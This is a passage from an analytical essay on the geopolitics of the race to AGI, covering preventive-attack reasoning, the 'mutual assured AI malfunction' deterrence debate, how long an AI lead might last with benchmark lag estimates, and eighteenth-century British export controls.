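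Patell and Guest look for ways to make a promise of restraint believable. A government could pledge restraint publicly, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same pledge and break it once it had AGI, because the gains would be far larger than the damage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states might no longer have the power to. A sincere government could also change its mind or lose office before the time came to keep its promise.

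Patell and Guest see more potential in steps that would make abuse difficult or impossible, though many of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI model behaves. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes a version in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself. Partial reassurance may still be enough. In the example, the follower stops wanting war once the value it expects from the leader's future conduct rises by a little over ten points.

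### What makes an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework for judging when the race might lead to war. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the framework's four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different kinds of attack, their costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The shift in power can vary in size, speed and duration.

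The size of the shift is p − q in the inequality. Leaders have most to fear if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military superiority. In his own chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state with nuclear weapons has much less to fear than this suggests. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its opponent's weapons in one strike or block every means of delivering them. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a realistic test beforehand, and the opponent could keep adding decoys and hiding places. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

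If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons make preventive war less attractive because they limit how much a follower can lose, as in the case above where it keeps a 30 percent chance, and make war more damaging to both sides. He accepts that AGI could still help a state seize less important territory and that fear of a disarming strike could cause a new nuclear arms race.

A sudden shift is more dangerous than a gradual one because the weaker side has less time to adapt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. Mazarr concedes that this account would not hold if there were a single, obvious threshold, most likely full recursive self-improvement.

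A follower that expects to stay behind permanently has much more reason to gamble than one that expects to catch up in a few years and only has to get through a period of weakness. How long the lead lasts therefore affects how much reassurance the follower needs. Patell and Guest note that a leader's promise of restraint only has to hold until the balance of power changes again.

An attack must also do enough damage to change who comes out ahead. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had less strategic effect than expected, chiefly because they need scarce human experts. He expects AI to ease that shortage, so cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme may be able to do more damage than past operations would lead us to expect.

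Attacking a rival risks retaliation and general war, but these risks are much lower for sabotage that nobody can trace. Suppose the leader's AGI would leave a follower 20 points worse off, and secret sabotage has a one-in-four chance of preventing it. The sabotage is worthwhile if the follower expects to lose less than five points by it, a third of what it would lose by going to war in the example. Mueller similarly argues that defences that lower the odds of success do little to discourage an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying. He adds that the attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage. The theory therefore gives much more reason to expect secret sabotage than open war, and more reason to expect many small delays than one decisive blow.

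Leaders who think that a stronger rival will attack them or make extreme demands see less value in waiting. Mueller says Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. But he criticises forecasts in which technology changes very quickly while relations between Washington and Beijing stay the same.

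Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Even then, leaders would have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. Few leaders are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, and Burdette and Demelash consider the probability of war low in absolute terms.

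Clark concludes from this that the officials who take AGI most seriously may also be the most willing to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants who saw a first-mover advantage did want a more aggressive response. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, though he doubts that a government could drown out companies that need to attract investors.

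### Attacks by followers and by leaders

In the example, the follower attacks because the leader is about to become stronger. The same inequality applies to a leader that already has AGI and sees a follower about to get it, since the leader would then lose power. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general. Their judgement is plausible because a state with AGI would know what the technology could do, while a follower would have to guess. AGI might also reduce the resources an attack requires or make it more likely to succeed.

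States that are behind in the race have their own motives for attacking. Mueller observes that such a state might happily accept an exchange of attacks on AI facilities, because it would be trading "its rook for an opponent's queen", so a threat to retaliate in kind would not deter it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

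Mueller suggests that, instead of sabotaging American research, China might let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and then put them to better use. Sabotage would undermine that plan by delaying the research China wanted to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

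### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy for superintelligence on the follower's motive to attack. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

The central claim of Hendrycks and colleagues is that no great power would do nothing while a rival made a bid for AI dominance. If the rival kept control of a superintelligence, it could overpower everyone else, as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. If it lost control, the AI itself could threaten every country, including the rival's allies. Other states would have reason to disable the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from making such a bid at all.

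The methods form an escalation ladder. It begins with espionage to find out what a rival is building, then moves to covert sabotage of its training runs. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, then physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

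The strategy also depends on measures to keep these threats from causing a war by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another, tie sabotage to specific security concerns and keep discussing which activities would provoke it. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Building data centres far from cities would limit deaths in an attack. Over time, states could add checks on the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

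Delaney separates the prediction that something like MAIM will happen from the advice that governments should encourage it. He divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the challenger:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
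| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's estimates, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The result still helps check the claim that MAIM is already the normal state of affairs, because someone can think each step is more likely than not and still think the whole chain is unlikely.

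### Can a rival see what is happening?

A state that threatens to stop superintelligence needs to know when someone is close to building it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

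Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", which makes spying easier. They are right that a state without a MAIM strategy could make the same mistake. But inspections may be hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by examining economic and military secrets. Delaney adds that spying on a project is easier than predicting how its results will affect the balance of power.

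In the same collection, Sarah Kreps sees the long, uncertain period before AGI as the main source of danger and argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because speed encourages competitors to cut corners. But a race can be more open without being faster, and only openness would help a government avoid attacking by mistake.

### Where is the red line?

Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold in a process made up of many small steps. Delaney describes how a leader could exploit this by adding computing power gradually, so that no single increase seemed worth a confrontation.

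Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursive self-improvement as a red line, but they argue that a threat does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals have not tested the limit. This example counters the claim that deterrence always needs a precise line, but recursive self-improvement is a gradual process, which is harder to police than a single destructive act. AI already does part of the research, so governments could argue for months about whether the people in charge of it were still directing it.

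David Abecassis has raised the opposite problem, that recursive self-improvement could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the process taking months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary. MAIM therefore works best when progress is slow enough to give rivals time to act but fast enough to give them enough reason to.

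Brundage would base threats on published safety and security standards instead. A country that broke the standards would first lose access to advanced chips or face trade sanctions, and other states would threaten force only in extreme cases. It is easier to show that a country has broken a written standard than that it is about to become dominant, though the rivals would have to agree on the standards first.

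### Can sabotage stop an AI project?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed the technology is. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and the best chips have fragile supply chains.

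These claims are compatible, because an attacker that only wants to delay a project does not have to destroy all of it. Software is harder to destroy than buildings, since a trained model is a set of files and copies stored elsewhere would survive the loss of a data centre, as would the human researchers' knowledge. Those copies would still need chips to run on, and a fleet of AI systems doing research would need a great many if it were large enough to frighten other governments. Sabotage could therefore slow a project for as long as computing power remained scarce, but it could not undo the progress already made.

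The target country could also move its work to hardened sites or spread training across many locations. Delaney considers this a serious problem for MAIM, but notes that these measures would take time and money, which might let a rival catch up. Sabotage could also cause harm without destroying anything. If the United States suspected tampering with its models, it might hesitate to trust them with military work.

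Mueller points out that AI facilities could come under attack in a war over something else, such as Taiwan, because they matter to an enemy's economy and armed forces. Similarly, the reported strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 suggest that such sites are physically vulnerable, but do not show that the attacker wanted to slow anyone's progress in AI. Damage to a few sites in one region also does not show that an attacker could cripple an industry as large and spread out as the American one.

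### Would the threat make anyone stop?

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme under threat as it would in an attack. Suppose the programme is worth 100 points and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ending it. Carrying on is then worth 20 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat works only if a successful attack would do more than 25 points of harm beyond ending the programme. A challenger could threaten that much extra harm, but this would bring the two countries closer to war.

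Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The threat could steer the rival away from recursive self-improvement and towards safer methods, or force it to spend money on protection. If the rival rejected every warning, other states would at least know what kind of rival they faced. This aim is more modest than preventing any bid for dominance, but Hendrycks and Khoja still think a state that foresaw such a strong response would hold back.

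Delaney suggests that China could make stopping more attractive by offering to limit its own programme in exchange. In the example, the leader would then stop if it valued the deal at more than 20 points, and the challenger would not have to threaten any extra harm. This brings back the commitment problem, since each side would have to trust the other to keep its promise, so the deal would depend on inspections.

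### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

In the earlier essay, Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. They called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say a bid for total dominance is also unilateral and coercive, and regard sabotage against it as self-defence. They also argue that a clear ladder of responses would let states signal their alarm with small acts before considering large ones.

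An escalation ladder helps only if both sides agree on how serious each step is, and an attack on AI may look more serious than the attacker intends. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and military power, so the victim may think a wider war has begun. Nuclear powers have avoided major direct conflict with one another, and physical strikes would break with that record. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, which is another reason to expect sabotage to stay near the bottom of the ladder.

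MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it relies on the ability to attack first, which affects how safe it is. Under MAD, each side has weapons that can survive a first strike, so neither gains by attacking first. Mazarr says MAIM reverses this logic. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two are different, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible.

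That is a good answer to critics who treat MAIM as a failed copy of MAD, but it does not remove the pressure to act early. A government that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has some freedom to wait out a false alarm. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its last chance to stop a superintelligence, so it has more reason to act on doubtful evidence.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand the race instead of threatening its rivals. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however the race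 goes and to keep options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In the inequality, resilience lowers the chance that a preventive attack succeeds, and better defences reduce how much a country loses if its rival gets ahead. The second effect is as important as the first, because a government that can survive in second place has less reason to attack the country in first.

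Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has much in common with this. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence gathering on AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its whole society against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other dangers. Mazarr thinks a growing series of accidents and malicious uses is a more realistic threat than one country's sudden rise to dominance.

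Protection is expensive, and a country has to pay for most of it before any attack happens. Mueller warns that an incomplete defence may achieve little, since an attacker can choose the weakest point, and that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. But most of these measures add little to a country's ability to attack, so they should alarm a rival less than new weapons would.

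They could still alarm a rival that relied on being able to sabotage the leader. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, while Rideout aims to make them less so. Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives others. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour, because weaker security would let other countries see what was going on. It would also make models easier to steal, which is hard to reconcile with what Hendrycks and colleagues want, which is to keep them away from terrorists.

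The choice depends largely on what rivals believe. Resilience makes sabotage less tempting to a follower that expects gradual change. But a follower that expects the leader's AI to put it at the leader's mercy may see hardened data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, and attack before they are finished. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, while American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. As long as these beliefs hold, Rideout is the safer policy, and the best time to build the protection is before either side starts to believe that it is running out of time.

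## How long an AI lead lasts

A follower has most reason to attack if it thinks it will never catch up. Whether it can catch up depends on how quickly the lead shrinks, which also affects whether the leader should try to hold the follower back. Doing so is a waste of effort if the follower will catch up within months anyway, and unnecessary if the lead will keep growing by itself. It makes most sense when the lead can last, but only if the leader defends it.

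### From a lead to domination

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". He argued that whether the front-runner gains one depends on how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the front-runner will probably finish before anyone else has properly begun. If it takes decades, several contestants will make the transition together and none is likely to get far enough ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

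A government with such an advantage might not use it. Bostrom thought human leaders would worry about what they could lose, and could not count on everyone beneath them to cooperate. But rulers would depend on far fewer people if obedient AI systems ran the government. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether a democracy with this advantage would mostly leave other countries alone or use its power to spread liberal democracy.

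A leader might be able to dominate without threatening anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether a country could do this through economic growth alone, without breaking international norms. As with Bostrom's argument, the answer depends on what happens to a lead when growth speeds up.

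### Six months at two speeds

Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, exactly six months later. Capability here means a quantity that can double, such as the amount of useful work a contestant's AI does in a day. With steady growth, capability doubles every two years. With accelerating growth, which might happen under recursive self-improvement, going from 100 to 200 takes two years, and the next three doublings take one year, six months and three months. The table shows the follower's capability when the leader reaches each level.

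| Leader's capability | Follower's capability with steady growth | Follower's capability with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 89 |
| 200 | 168 | 160 |
| 400 | 336 | 267 |
| 800 | 673 | 400 |
| 1,600 | 1,345 | 533 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. With steady growth, the gap widens from 16 units to 255, but the follower always has 84 percent of the leader's capability. With accelerating growth, the follower falls from 89 percent of the leader's capability to a third, though it is still six months behind. Coefficient Giving compares this to the Tour de France, where riders who were close together spread out when they reach a descent. Coefficient Giving also models poor countries that adopt AI late. In its central scenario, their average incomes end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

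Acceleration cannot go on for ever. If growth stopped at 1,600, the follower would reach that level six months later and the lead would be gone. Recursive self-improvement could therefore give the leader an enormous advantage that lasts only a few months, unless the leader uses those months to do something with a longer effect, such as disarming the follower or shutting down its AI programme. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a United States that reached superintelligence first would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it too.

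### Outgrowing everyone else

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Forethought expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country can then spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output. It illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, larger economies grow faster. Suppose one bloc begins with 60 percent of world output and another with 40 percent. By the time the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has only about tripled, and the larger has 98 percent of the total.

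Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull away, since countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point alone, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

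Cutting off trade would also deprive the leader of things it cannot easily make, such as the Dutch machines used in chip factories. Forethought expects that loss to be brief if the economy is doubling every year or faster. Members of a dominant bloc might also hesitate because a majority of them could later do the same to the rest. A shared ideology might reassure them, and a single dominant country would not have this problem.

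Forethought takes copying more seriously than any of these objections. If the United States led in AI, its companies would compete to sell their services abroad. American AI systems might show German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, including those to friendly democracies.

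The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc would extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Unclaimed resources could help make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would dominate economically. Forethought is unsure whether a modest lead on Earth would be enough to claim most of those resources.

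### Copying

The follower in the table repeats the leader's work at the leader's speed, but a real follower can catch up faster by copying the leader's discoveries or stealing its models. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three. Only level five would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. A follower that stole the newest model could erase most of its lag at once, if it had the chips and skills to run and improve the model.

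Copying keeps leads short only while it is faster than invention. If the leader makes an advance every twelve months and the follower needs four months to copy it, the follower has caught up for most of the year. If advances start to arrive every three months and copying still takes four, the follower falls another month behind with each one. Participants in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that an intelligence explosion would move faster than leaks and spying, which happen at human speed. On that view, a head start of years would definitely be enough for even a small nation to outgrow the world, and a head start of months might be, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. But a follower six months behind could use its own AI to imitate products and break into computers, so copying should also get faster, though nobody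 knows by how much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single step in AI would bring domination. A very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's models, but not over a rival one step behind. To dominate, the leader might have to reach level 30 while everyone else was at level 15. They cite Brundage and Werner's argument that extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

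An intelligence explosion could put the leader fifteen levels ahead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and an AI that the leader cannot control gives it no decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 in an illustrative game, where the numbers only rank the outcomes. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, so a contestant no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their objections are not conclusive. For example, AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train its successors, which would not run into the same diminishing returns.

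### Inventing and using

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries become leading powers far more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies than by inventing it first. This takes decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers. Michael Horowitz similarly argues that a military innovation most benefits the armed forces that can afford it and reorganise around it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the American and Japanese navies did more to change how they fought.

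Kahl and Mitre expect the same of AI. They think that as the best models become easier to obtain, success will depend on who uses them most effectively. Ding and Allan Dafoe think advances in AI are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance, partly because military strength depends on having large numbers of important weapons. A country with the best AI would still have to manufacture weapons such as drones.

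These arguments would be weaker if AI could do an engineer's job, since a shortage of skilled people helped slow the adoption of earlier technologies. Adoption might then take years instead of decades. It would still require factories and electricity, and armies would still have to change their habits, so six months seems a short time to turn better models into greater national power.

Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds without predicting which side is right. The worlds combine the answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Copying is easy if espionage, leaked models, distillation or clever training on older chips is enough to catch up, and hard if the frontier also requires the best hardware, unusual data and experienced institutions.

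If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman expect Washington to tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them. If copying is easy, the United States should put more effort into withstanding AI-enabled attacks. Chip controls would then delay China somewhat at most, and would be nearly useless if China had a good alternative to American hardware. But a short lead could still be valuable if progress compounded quickly, because the leader would start compounding its gains sooner.

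The three answers also affect one another. Export controls make copying harder. Sullivan and Feldman think an American superintelligence would probably make China start racing "overnight". They treat a permanent lead as an extreme possibility rather than the normal case to plan for.

### How far behind the followers are

To measure the capability gap, researchers give many models the same tests. They take the follower's best model on a given day and find how long ago the leader's best model was about as good. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines scores from many tests. Its comparison of the United States and China counts two models as equal if their index scores are within one point. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and 2025 was American. The gap was widest, at 14 months, before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4 in May 2024.

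Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so comparisons of open and closed models largely measure the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI published one estimate of the gap for the period up to October 2025 and updated it for the first five months of 2026.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates individual models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and used 16 sets of tests and 35 models to estimate the lag. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimated how hard each question was and how able each model was. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's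 model solves half the time.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 368.

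| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
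| Mozilla | Task length, open and closed models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch's four-month figure favors open models, because it counts one as level if it could plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short. Epoch's average gap for early 2026 is eight points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

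The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the model it matched had changed. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so launch-day figures make followers look closer than they usually are. By Raschka's count, the launch-day lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, with no clear trend.

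The choice of tests makes a larger difference. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the Americans, but CAISI's put it eight months behind. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, and both got nearly everything right. On an unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

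*How far behind are open models?* examines 17 sets of tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers work harder at raising their scores on public tests. Once developers have tuned their models to a test, the test is a worse measure of how well those models would handle a new problem.

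Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages do not measure how long the follower needs to close the gap. They also shrink when a test becomes easy for everyone, even if the leader is still far ahead on harder work.

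Kimi K3's results show that the size of an AI lead can depend heavily on the type of task. On 35 tests selected by its developer, Moonshot, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. Its overall score was 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a similar weakness in GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

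Closed models may be further ahead of open ones in everyday use than in benchmark scores. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers them more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag of open models at 6 to 18 months throughout their history. Lambert is nevertheless surprised that the leaders, with so much more computing power, are not further ahead.

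The longer estimates are probably more useful for judging power, because armed forces and research laboratories need models that can solve unfamiliar problems, and hacking has military value. A reasonable estimate is that the best Chinese models in 2026 are six to ten months behind on this kind of work, though only about three months behind on some public indexes.

### What unreleased models hide

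All these estimates leave out models that companies have finished but not released, or released too narrowly for outsiders to test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score on the index.

Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its models immediately. If the Chinese company releases a comparable model six months after the American release, its real lag is ten months. If both companies wait four months, the real lag is six months. The hidden part of the lead is the difference between the two delays, and outsiders know neither delay.

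The evidence on recursive self-improvement has a serious gap because a company can use a model for AI research long before selling access to it. A lead could therefore begin to accelerate inside the company while public scores still looked normal.

### What would settle the argument

The frontier has already sped up once without leaving followers far behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its index became nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch first estimated that open models lagged by three months on average and later estimated four, so followers must have sped up too. This is good evidence that copying helps followers keep up. But Epoch also finds that the frontier rose in a straight line after September 2024, by 14 points a year. One change of pace followed by steady progress is much milder than the acceleration in the table.

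A continuous speed-up in AI research would test the argument for a lasting lead. At 14 points a year, a follower six months behind trails the leader by seven points. If progress became ten times as fast, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, the same lag would put the follower 70 points behind, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. To stay within seven points, it would have to cut its lag to about 18 days.

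The most useful measurement is therefore how many months followers lag on private tests while frontier progress is accelerating, preferably with unreleased models included. If the lag shrinks as fast as progress speeds up, followers are copying quickly enough to keep up, and the leader gains little. If it stays at six months or grows, followers will fall far behind in capability, at least until progress slows again. Test scores alone would not satisfy Ding and Horowitz, who would also look for a rise in the leader's military strength or share of world output before a follower had time to adopt similar technology.

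## What earlier technology leaders did to their rivals

Past governments with a technological lead had to decide whether to keep a machine, a material or a method from their rivals, and a few had to decide whether to bomb a rival's nuclear sites. They did not know how long their lead would last if they did nothing. Historians can now compare what many of these governments believed with what their rivals were doing.

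### Britain's ban on machines and craftsmen

In the eighteenth century, Parliament tried to keep Britain's new industrial machines and the people who understood them at home. It had already banned the export of stocking-knitting frames in 1695. An Act of 1718 punished anyone who enticed a craftsman abroad, and a craftsman who ignored an order to return could lose his property and his status as a British subject. Between 1774 and 1786, as cotton spinning became mechanised, Parliament banned exports of most textile machinery, and then of equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which helped coordinate the policy, to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

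Craftsmen carried much of the technology in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the machinery in Rhode Island from memory. His spinning machines started work in 1790, nineteen years after Richard Arkwright founded his water-powered mill in Derbyshire. Some emigrants lied to get out. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had taken his cutlery tools to Boston. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a satirical poem defending them.

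Smugglers also took machines out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's article, describes them loading heavy machinery at major ports, with insurance available against discovery. British diplomats could rarely identify lawbreakers abroad, apart from one energetic consul in Philadelphia. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* recounts how France had been recruiting British workers and acquiring British machines throughout the century.

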